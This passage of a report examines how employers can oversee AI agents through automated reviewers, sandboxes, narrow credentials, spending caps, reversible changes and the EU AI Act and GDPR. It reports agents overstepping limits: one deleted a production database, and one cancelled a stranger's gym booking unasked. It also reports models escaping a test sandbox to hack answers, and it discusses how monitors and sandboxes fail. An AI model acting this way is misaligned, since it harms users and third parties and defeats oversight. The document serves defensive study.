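The main argument for replacing user approval is that it works badly. In Anthropic's experiment, typical users refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and many had turned the prompts off. For them, a reviewer that misses 17% or even 30% is a large improvement. Automated review has also stopped serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

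Most of the favorable evidence comes from companies judging their own products. Anthropic designed or paid for most of the tests in the table, and OpenAI produced the published figures for auto-review in ordinary use. The independent tests had much worse results, but those researchers deliberately chose cases that would be hard for auto mode. A neutral estimate would need a random sample of real work. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to label about 500,000 actions to find 500 dangerous ones, enough to measure the miss rate to within about three percentage points. Only the companies that run the agents have records on that scale, so outside researchers would need access to those records.

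The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could be the agent. If that model tends to mistake a shared folder for a private one, it could make the mistake as the agent and then approve it as the reviewer. Kiro's reviewer also uses an Anthropic model, so an error in one company's models could affect several products.

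Using another company's model as the reviewer might help, but it can't supply missing information. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, and the classifier still let most of the hidden harm through.

Adding a second reviewer can also do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. The best reviewer wrongly approved one forbidden request. A second reviewer caught that request but also refused 171 valid requests that the first had approved. Employers should therefore test the reviewers together and measure how much legitimate work they block.

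An automated reviewer can also block an action without having judged it. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model to explain its decisions in a set format, it failed to give a usable answer in about three-quarters of cases. The software blocked all of those actions, so a count of blocked actions would have made the model look cautious. Fixing the output format solved this and revealed the model's real mistakes.

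Users may also stop looking once a reviewer handles their approval prompts, though Anthropic's experiment suggests they would catch little of what the reviewer misses anyway. The problem is more serious when the reviewer returns control to the user after three refusals. The user then has to judge an unusual action in the middle of work they haven't been following, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If most of the earlier blocks were false alarms, the user also has a reason to approve the action without much thought. None of the tests above measured what people do at that point.

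Anthropic and OpenAI don't rely on the automated reviewer alone for work where a mistake would be very serious. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand, and its *Choose a permission mode* still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. When OpenAI runs long-lived agents internally, it combines auto-review with sandboxes, separate identities for agents, and monitoring.

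Anthropic's advice is sensible, but it requires users to know in advance when the stakes will be high. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in a test environment, so its user would have had little reason to turn off auto mode. An employer can set an ask rule beforehand, which makes Claude Code request approval for a particular tool even in auto mode. The furniture shop could set one for canceling orders and leave other actions to the reviewer. The employee would then see a prompt for the second chair, though he would still have to check the customer's October payments before answering.

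## Limits enforced outside the model

Ask rules and automated reviewers control whether an action may run. An employer can also make an action impossible for the agent. If the furniture shop's agent has no permission to cancel orders, it can't cancel the second chair, however it interprets the complaint.

Telling the agent not to cancel orders is much weaker. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane concluded that written safety rules like the ones he had given his agent are "advisory, not enforcing."

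Blocking certain commands is stronger than an instruction, but the filter checks a command's text, not its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that a harness that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would also have to block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other alternatives. Filters with this weakness contributed to 52 of their 290 reports. A limit is more reliable when the system that performs the action enforces it, such as the operating system for files or the payment system for refunds.

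### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system checks every attempt to open a file or connect to a network, whichever command caused it. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its internet connections must go through a separate program that checks each address against a list of allowed sites. These limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

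The default settings leave several gaps:

| Default in Claude Code | How an employer can close the gap |
|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | Require it through the administrator's settings |
| It covers only shell commands, not file tools or most connectors | Run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine |
| Commands can read most of the computer, including files with passwords | List the files to protect, or block reading outside the project |
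| The agent can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and a matching allow rule approves this without a prompt | Turn off retries |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | Make Claude Code refuse to start |

Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent can write only to the current workspace and has no network access unless the user allows it. In the cloud version, passwords and keys are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

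Sandboxes can block legitimate work while leaving important files exposed. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked tests or stopped a project from building, but an agent inside one could still delete any project file it was allowed to edit. In March, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability.

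A very capable model may also escape its sandbox. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, described a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and was measuring the models' maximum hacking ability, so the test is weak evidence of how often an office agent would try to escape. It does show that a sandbox's security depends on the software around it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, for the strongest separation.

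### Separate identities and narrow credentials

An agent that uses an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, and the logs may show its actions as the employee's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. The employer can then see which agent did what and disable one without locking out the employee.

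Least privilege should cover what the agent can do as well as what it can read. The furniture shop could let its agent issue refunds but leave cancellations to the employee. For the customer with two chairs, the agent would still refund the wrong $180, but the warehouse would ship the chair. But the employee would have to handle every legitimate cancellation himself.

Narrow permissions can still fail if someone uses the agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. In one of the agencies' invented examples, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere on company computers. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A better design would check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's, and give the agent a tool that can only install updates.

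Credentials should also expire. If a token lasts an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file next month can't use it. Railway's newer connector for agents uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk, according to Abdelwahab. An expiring token still needs narrow permissions, because a nine-second deletion can easily happen within the hour.

Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential when the request goes to an approved site. This makes the credential hard to steal, but if it allows deletions, the agent can still use it to delete things.

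### Spending and rate limits

Suppose the furniture shop handles 40 complaints a day and refunds an average of $100 on each, or $4,000 a day. One night, its agent misapplies a rule and starts refunding every order it opens, one per minute. After eight hours, it has paid out $48,000. A daily cap of $6,000 would stop it after an hour, and a limit of ten refunds an hour would keep the loss to $8,000.

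The payment system has to enforce the cap, and the cap has to cover all the shop's agents combined. If each agent has its own $6,000 limit, five agents can lose $30,000.

A cap also blocks legitimate refunds on an unusual day. If a billing fault double-charges 100 customers, the agent can repay only 60 before a manager has to raise the limit. The cap also won't catch three wrong refunds among 40, because the total is still under the limit.

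### Confirmation from the receiving system

Crane wanted Railway to make users confirm destructive operations in a way that an agent couldn't. He suggested typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. But an agent can look up the name and type it, and one with access to the user's mailbox could answer the email. A text message to a phone the agent can't control would be safer.

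Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a simpler check in the company's database software. If the software detects that a popular AI agent is running it, it won't reset a database without the user's explicit permission. This check should stop many accidents, but it could miss an agent that the software doesn't recognize or one that erases the data with another program.

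The receiving system can usually provide facts that the agent's harness lacks. Railway could have told Crane that the volume held production data and which service was using it. But requiring confirmation interrupts ordinary scripts, such as one that deletes temporary storage every night, and can add to approval fatigue.

### Stopping an agent from outside

A dependable stop button has to work without the model's cooperation, unlike the messages Yue sent to her agent.

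Shutting down the agent's process prevents its next tool call but may not stop other agents it has started or jobs it has sent to another computer. Revoking its credentials can stop those too, if the receiving systems check permissions for every action. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an old approval can remain in force after conditions change.

The guidance also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The furniture shop could suspend refunds if the agent pays the same customer three times in a day. Any automatic stop will sometimes interrupt legitimate work and may leave a job half-finished, with a refund paid but no letter sent. The shop should keep logs that the agent can't edit, so the employee can see where to resume.

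### Making mistakes reversible

An employer can let an agent work without approval at every step if it can undo the results. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | What it does | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged changes | Holds changes until someone applies them | Time for review | The reviewer misses a bad change |
| Snapshots | Saves earlier versions to go back to | Storage, and any good work done since | The agent deletes the snapshots too |
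| Delayed deletion | Keeps deleted data for a fixed period | Storage and waiting | Nobody notices in time, or the agent can skip the delay |
| Independent backups | Keeps copies that the agent can't reach | Setup and regular testing | The copy is old or won't restore |

Railway already stages changes that customers make in its dashboard, so a customer who adds a service or removes a database can review the change before it takes effect. Railway's own agent also stages destructive operations for review. The furniture shop could likewise hold its letters in an outbox until the afternoon.

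Delayed deletion protects data only if the agent can't end the delay. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* says deleted items stay in the trash for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately. Railway keeps deleted volumes for only 48 hours, but nobody can shorten this period, including Railway's staff, according to an automated reply in the support forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026).

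A 48-hour delay before deletion may still be too short. PocketOS's data disappeared on a Friday afternoon, and a company that didn't notice until Monday would have been too late to recover it. Delayed deletion also doesn't help if an agent overwrites good data with bad data. Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44% involved writing to files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets.

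Snapshots can restore overwritten data. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes an option to restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. Restoring creates a second database and leaves the original running, so the customer can compare the two before switching.

To protect against the deletion of a whole project, Railway recommends exporting a copy every night and storing it elsewhere. But its example puts the copy in the same project's storage, where an account-wide token could presumably delete both. Storing it with a different provider would be safer, as long as the agent's computer doesn't hold the password.

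Railway also recommends restoring a backup as a test and recording how long the restore takes and how old the backup is. An employer can use these figures to estimate how long an outage would last and how much recent work would be lost.

### YoloFS: changes that wait for the user

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that combines several of these methods. It sits between the agent and the computer's files, and works like this:

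1. The agent runs a command. If the command changes a file, YoloFS saves the change separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the changed version.
2. If the command tries to open a file that might be private, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file or folder, which applies to every command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
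3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
4. When the job is finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

Programmers can already undo many changes with git, but git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete. YoloFS covers all the files the agent can reach, and restoring a snapshot doesn't erase the record of what went wrong.

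The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 routine jobs that secretly caused damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten jobs and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for any.

In the other three jobs, the agent accepted the damage as part of the work. One installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults, and the agent decided this was normal. The original files were still intact, but the user would have had to notice the problem during the final review. The researchers didn't test whether users would. Their projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changed files was short. A harmful change would be easier to miss among hundreds of others.

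On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of approval requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex did just as well with its ordinary sandbox, succeeding every time with an average of 0.4 requests. YoloFS added only 3.5 seconds to a large programming job when it applied more than 100,000 changed files.

YoloFS works only on files and only on Linux. It can't hold back a refund, an email or a command sent to Railway. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and other systems could offer the same functions, but developers would have to build them into each system.

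### What nobody can undo

Some actions have lasting effects even with good backups:

- **Sent emails.** Software can hold a message for ten minutes, but after it goes out, the shop can only send a correction.
- **Disclosures.** An employer can replace a leaked password, but it can't make sure that everyone has deleted a leaked customer list.
- **Some payments.** A customer may agree to return a mistaken refund, while a fraudster who receives a bank transfer probably won't.
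- **Missed deadlines.** PocketOS recovered its data, but too late for the people collecting cars on Saturday morning.

For these actions, the employer has to rely on narrow permissions, caps and approval beforehand.

### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

For actions that can be undone, better recovery may save more than a more accurate agent. If n is the number of destructive mistakes in a year, r the chance of recovering from each, L the cost of a permanent loss and c the cost of a recovery, then

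expected loss = n × [(1 − r) × L + r × c]

Suppose a permanent loss costs $100,000 and a recovery costs $2,000. These amounts are invented, but the 60% chance of recovery in the first row matches the share of recoverable cases in the reports Zhong and colleagues studied.

| | Mistakes per year | Chance of recovery | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 60% | $41,200 |
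| Half as many mistakes | 0.5 | 60% | $20,600 |
| Better recovery | 1 | 95% | $6,900 |
| Both | 0.5 | 95% | $3,450 |

The employer would have to prevent about five of every six mistakes to save as much as better recovery does here. Even if good backups made everyone careless, mistakes would have to become almost six times as common before the employer was worse off.

But recovery also has to be quick. If each recovery cost $20,000 because customers couldn't work until it was finished, better recovery would leave an expected loss of $24,000 and halving the mistakes would leave $26,000, so the two would be about equally useful. For a disclosure, r is close to zero, and only preventing mistakes helps.

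### Replaying the PocketOS deletion

The controls would have made very different contributions at PocketOS:

| Control | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A token that could only manage web domains | No deletion |
| An expired token | No deletion |
| Confirmation on Crane's phone, naming the production database | No deletion, if he read it |
| A sandbox | No deletion, if it blocked the token's file or Railway's address |
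| A spending or rate limit | No effect, because one free command did the damage |
| A stop button | Too late |
| A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion | An outage, but no lost data |
| A nightly backup with another provider | An outage and the loss of less than a day's data |

A narrower token would have helped only if it restricted the types of operation the agent could perform. Besides the account-wide token that the agent found, Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging. But Crane had created his token to manage domains for the company's services, so it probably needed access to production, and a production token that could also delete volumes would have allowed the same mistake.

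It's also unclear whether the sandbox would have prevented the deletion. The agent was working on a system hosted by Railway, so a list of allowed sites might well have included Railway's address. YoloFS might have prompted Crane for permission before the agent opened the file containing the token, but probably not if that file was in the project folder. It couldn't have stopped the deletion itself.

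### What Railway changed

Railway announced the 48-hour delay for deletions through its API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), a week after PocketOS lost its data. Railway also delayed deleting the backups stored with a volume. When someone deletes a volume, the workspace's administrators now receive an email with a link to restore it, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The volume is frozen until someone uses the link, so an application that depends on it would still stop working.

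This fixes the worst part of what happened to PocketOS, but an agent with a powerful token can still cause an outage. Abdelwahab promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives, but he didn't announce tokens restricted to particular operations. Railway's backup guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups and that only copies stored elsewhere survive when a project is deleted.

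Railway has also had to protect different kinds of storage separately. In August, Railway (2026) added a way to cancel the deletion of a storage bucket, which holds files rather than a database. Customers previously couldn't do this from the dashboard.

### Whether users will leave the limits on

A strict limit can make an agent useless, and users may then remove the limit. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to run blocked commands outside the sandbox pushed users to disable it entirely. In their file tests, Google's Gemini agent completed only 75% of the tasks, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to files outside the project. It also needed 2.2 approvals per task, more than any other agent tested.

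The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, which is stricter than many employers will accept. That advice would probably rule out the furniture shop's agent, which reads customer records and pays refunds. The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it gradually, which seems more practical for a shop that has already decided to use one.

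Good limits can also make an agent more useful, because it doesn't have to ask permission for every action within them, as Anthropic argues in *Beyond permission prompts*. According to Inventive HQ, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure safety, but users who see fewer prompts have less reason to turn the protection off. YoloFS also reduced prompts without reducing the number of completed tasks.

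Employers can also prevent staff from removing limits. OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in a sandbox and to get approval before the agent connects to unfamiliar websites. Such rules work best if staff can quickly get an exception for a legitimate task, since otherwise they may switch to an agent the employer doesn't control.

Employees can loosen some limits that look mandatory. The University of Vermont tells its staff that they can't override an administrator's rule blocking Claude Code from a file, but they can let sandboxed commands read more files. An employer should therefore log in as an ordinary employee and try to remove each limit before relying on it.

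## What employers and the law need to specify

Someone other than the employee who uses the agent usually has to choose these limits. The furniture shop's employee had typed only one sentence before the agent canceled the second chair. The owner had connected the agent to the billing system and let it cancel orders, and the developer had designed a permission prompt that shows an order number but not the customer's other payments. Under a policy that holds the employee responsible for whatever the agent produces, the blame falls on the person who had the least chance of preventing the mistake.

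Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, employers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users. Product notices and company guidelines tell users to review, audit and double-check, but rarely give them the means to do so.

A reviewer needs time to read a request, information to judge it, and authority to change what happens next. Suppose the shop names its employee as the agent's overseer and gives him 20 minutes a day to review 80 prompts, or 15 seconds for each. If he notices that the agent confuses customers who have two orders, he can refuse one refund, but he can't change the agent's settings, so it may make the same mistake tomorrow.

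### Dividing the work

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of how a company could divide these responsibilities. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Decide which jobs agents may do, what data they may use, and how staff escalate problems |
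| Product teams | Design the agent, test it before launch and monitor it afterward |
| Security teams | Set minimum protections and regularly try to break them |
| Users | Attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults |

In a five-person shop, the owner would have to do the first three jobs or buy them from a supplier. IMDA advises companies to write the supplier's obligations into the contract, including security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking the supplier for narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls, and giving the agent less access if the supplier doesn't offer them. A small shop probably can't negotiate terms with a large AI company, but it can limit the agent's access.

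Users can still do the final check in some jobs. IMDA describes agents at PwC Singapore that draft sections of internal reports, which staff correct and approve before anyone relies on them. User review works there because the agents only produce drafts.

In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single company or group can make agents reliable and secure. They divide the responsibility among developers, employers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

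### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages give the current text. Both articles apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

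- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

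The furniture shop's overseer, who can't change the agent's settings, might not have the authority that Article 26 requires. He also has too little time. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "the necessary support".

Some of the abilities in Article 14 fit agents badly. Nobody can reverse a sent email, and a stop button wouldn't have helped during the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. But the article also requires oversight measures to match the system's autonomy and risks, so a regulator could expect an agent to wait for approval before actions like these.

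Neither article requires anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. Article 14 uses the word "effectively" but sets no test or minimum catch rate. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the AI system but not the person overseeing it. An employer could therefore appoint a trained reviewer, keep all the logs, and never find out that she misses most of the dangerous requests.

The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness, because someone can know about the bias and still approve too many requests. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. An employer that sends its reviewer 80 similar requests a day creates much of the problem, regardless of what is in the provider's manual.

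### Which workplace agents the high-risk rules leave out

These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, they now apply from August 2, 2028. The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but require the Commission to publish guidelines on applying both, which could still include how to test a reviewer.

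Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

In employment, according to the copy of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk uses include recruiting people, making decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The annex covers seven other areas, including education, law enforcement, and essential services such as public benefits and credit. The list is exhaustive, so many ordinary workplace agents fall outside it, even if they can do a lot of damage. If the furniture shop were in the EU, its agents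 would probably fall on these sides of the line:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answers complaints and pays refunds | No |
| Writes code and manages the shop's customer database | No |
| Schedules meetings and books travel | No |
| Processes suppliers' invoices | No |
| Ranks applicants for a warehouse job | Yes |
| Gives difficult complaints to whichever employee has resolved them fastest | Yes |

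The agents that deleted Yue's emails and PocketOS's database would probably be outside the list too. Article 4 of the Act applies more widely, but it covers only AI literacy. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July, they have only had to take measures to support it, without having to guarantee any particular level.

The answers in the table also depend on how the developer presents the agent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. An all-purpose office agent could therefore be high-risk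 even at a shop that uses it only for invoices.

An employer can also take on the developer's duties. If the shop ranked job applicants with an agent sold only for customer service, it would be changing the agent's intended purpose and could become the agent's provider under the Act.

In the same draft, the European Commission explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. X0PA, a recruitment company in one of IMDA's case studies, has people approve its agents' shortlists and final selections. That may be a good safeguard, but the agents would probably still be high-risk in the EU. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change that, because the Commission would assess them together if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

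A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people, and an agent that scores applicants probably does.

### Decisions with no person behind them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to agents that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

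There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A refused $180 refund may not be significant enough for Article 22, but an agent's decision to refuse a loan or reject a job applicant probably is. The PocketOS deletion falls outside the article because deleting a database isn't a decision about a person, even though it left people without their rental cars.

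A reviewer can make a legal difference here, unlike under the AI Act. If a person really makes the decision, it isn't based solely on automated processing, so employers have a reason to add someone who only clicks "approve". European data protection authorities don't accept a token reviewer. They expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

This test depends on what the reviewer does, so it comes closer than Article 26 to requiring evidence. An approval log alone is weak evidence. An employer would have a better case if it could show which records the reviewer opened, how long she took, and how she handled deliberately wrong requests.

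Even when people have a right to ask for human intervention, it can also come too late to correct an agent's mistake. An employer can reconsider a rejected application a week later if the job is still open, but not if the agent has already hired someone else.

### Guidance written for agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an early analysis of agents and data protection in January 2026, which it explicitly said was not guidance, according to Inside Privacy. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, quotes the ICO's main point: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The firm adds that it can be harder to tell which company decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) and which handles the data on its behalf (the processor). For example, if the shop's agent chooses an outside address-checking service by itself,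 the shop may not know that it has a new processor.

The Australian Signals Directorate advised organizations in July to set approval points for higher-risk actions, keep comprehensive logs, and make sure people can review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. It also recommended regular adversarial testing. These checks on the agent are useful, but the advice doesn't include measuring whether the people at the approval points catch problems.

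IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. Employers can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. IMDA also says reviewers need to know the work well enough to judge it, and that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the employer can require the reviewer to write down a reason before deciding. If the reviewer can't be reached, the system should refuse the action.

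According to IMDA, Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. This should help users understand prompts they otherwise couldn't, though the explanation could be wrong. A user's approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so one click can create an allow rule. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

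IMDA's indicators show whether reviewers are active, but a high approval rate, like the 97% for Claude Code, doesn't show how many dangerous requests they catch. If nine people in a team of ten approve everything and the tenth reads carefully, looking for unusual reviewers will even single out the careful one. Planting dangerous requests as a test measures the catch rate directly.

An employer in the EU should also be careful about how it collects this evidence, because an AI system that scores reviewers' performance could itself be high-risk under Annex III. Simple software that counts how many planted requests each reviewer refused probably wouldn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

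| Text | What it expects from human review | Does it ask for evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Not specifically: it sets no test or catch rate |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who can change the decision, if the employer says the decision isn't solely automated | Partly: token review isn't enough |
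| Australian Signals Directorate | Approval points for higher-risk actions | It asks for tests of the agent, not the reviewer |
| IMDA | Approval of important actions by people who understand them | Yes, but its suggested indicators are indirect |

### An agent that canceled someone's gym class

Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, retells a story from ABC News and other outlets about Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products. Andrew had been using an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. When he was fourth on the waitlist for a popular class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

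The agent replied that the gym's booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. Andrew hadn't told it to interfere with anyone else's booking. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't put the other member back. He later used the agent to report the flaw to the company that supplies the booking software.

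Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that four parties could be liable in Australia, depending on the circumstances. He didn't say who was liable in this case. There are arguments for and against each of them:

| Possible liable party | What it controlled | What it could say in its defense |
|---|---|---|
| The user, Andrew | The goal and the agent's access to his account | He never asked it to cancel anyone else's place |
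| The developer of the agent software | Whether a cancellation needed approval | Andrew chose to install the software and connect it to the gym |
| The model developer, Anthropic | How the model was trained to respond when it finds a weakness | It didn't choose the tools or the account |
| The operator of the booking system | Whether one member could cancel another's place | It didn't cancel the place |

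The wording of Andrew's request could matter. If he asked only whether the agent could move him up, he may have expected an answer before it did anything. But the agent had already found a way to book classes several weeks beyond the gym's normal limit, so he might have had reason to think it would look for ways around the rules.

The simplest way to prevent the cancellation would have been for the operator to check that each member could cancel only their own booking. This check would also have stopped a human from exploiting the same flaw. But if only operators were liable, agent developers would have less reason to stop their products from exploiting other flaws. Making only the user liable would give both companies little incentive to prevent such incidents, and most users can't inspect a booking system.

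The same thing could happen at work if the furniture shop's employee asked an agent to get an earlier delivery slot and the agent canceled another company's slot with the carrier. The other company would probably complain to the shop or the carrier first. The contract between the shop and its supplier might let the shop recover some of the cost, but the other company did not sign it.

The shop would also need a record of what the agent did, because the agent's later explanation would be weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS. The harness's log should record the employee's request and each tool call, and the carrier's log should record which account sent the cancellation. Without these logs, it would be hard to tell whether an employee requested an action or the agent chose it.

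### The three rules, rewritten for agents

An employer that adopts new rules should assign each one to a person who can change the settings it depends on. The employer should also calculate how many actions that person can review, and find another way to limit any actions beyond that number.

The evidence for each rule needs a large enough sample. If a reviewer catches every one of n planted requests, the employer can be 95% confident that her miss rate for similar requests is below x, where

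(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

Catching 20 out of 20 planted dangerous requests shows only that the miss rate is probably below 14%. To show that it is probably below 5%, she would have to catch 59 out of 59, which would take about three months at one per working day. The same calculation works for a random sample of finished jobs in which no errors are found. It doesn't cover dangerous requests that look very different from the planted ones.

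In the rewritten rules below, the employee who uses the agent still has to state the goal clearly and report problems.

| Old rule | Failed assumption | New rule | Responsible person | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review output before using it | The output has no effect until someone has read it | List the serious actions that nobody can undo. Block each one until a reviewer with enough time and information approves it, and refuse it if nobody answers | The manager who authorizes the agent, who also sets the reviewer's workload | The reviewer catches planted requests, and listed actions fail when nobody approves them |
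| Check the facts | All the facts are in the draft, and nothing else depends on them yet | Compare finished work with records the agent can't change, and let the agent report that it couldn't find an answer | The person in charge of the affected records, such as the bookkeeper | Someone checks a random sample of jobs against the original records, including jobs the agent reported as successful |
| Keep confidential data out of prompts | The employee types in everything the system receives | Give the agent only the data each job needs, and restrict where it can send that data | The administrator who connects the agent to accounts and files | Attempts to open another customer's record or send a dummy file outside the company fail, and still fail after every change to the agent's tools or permissions |
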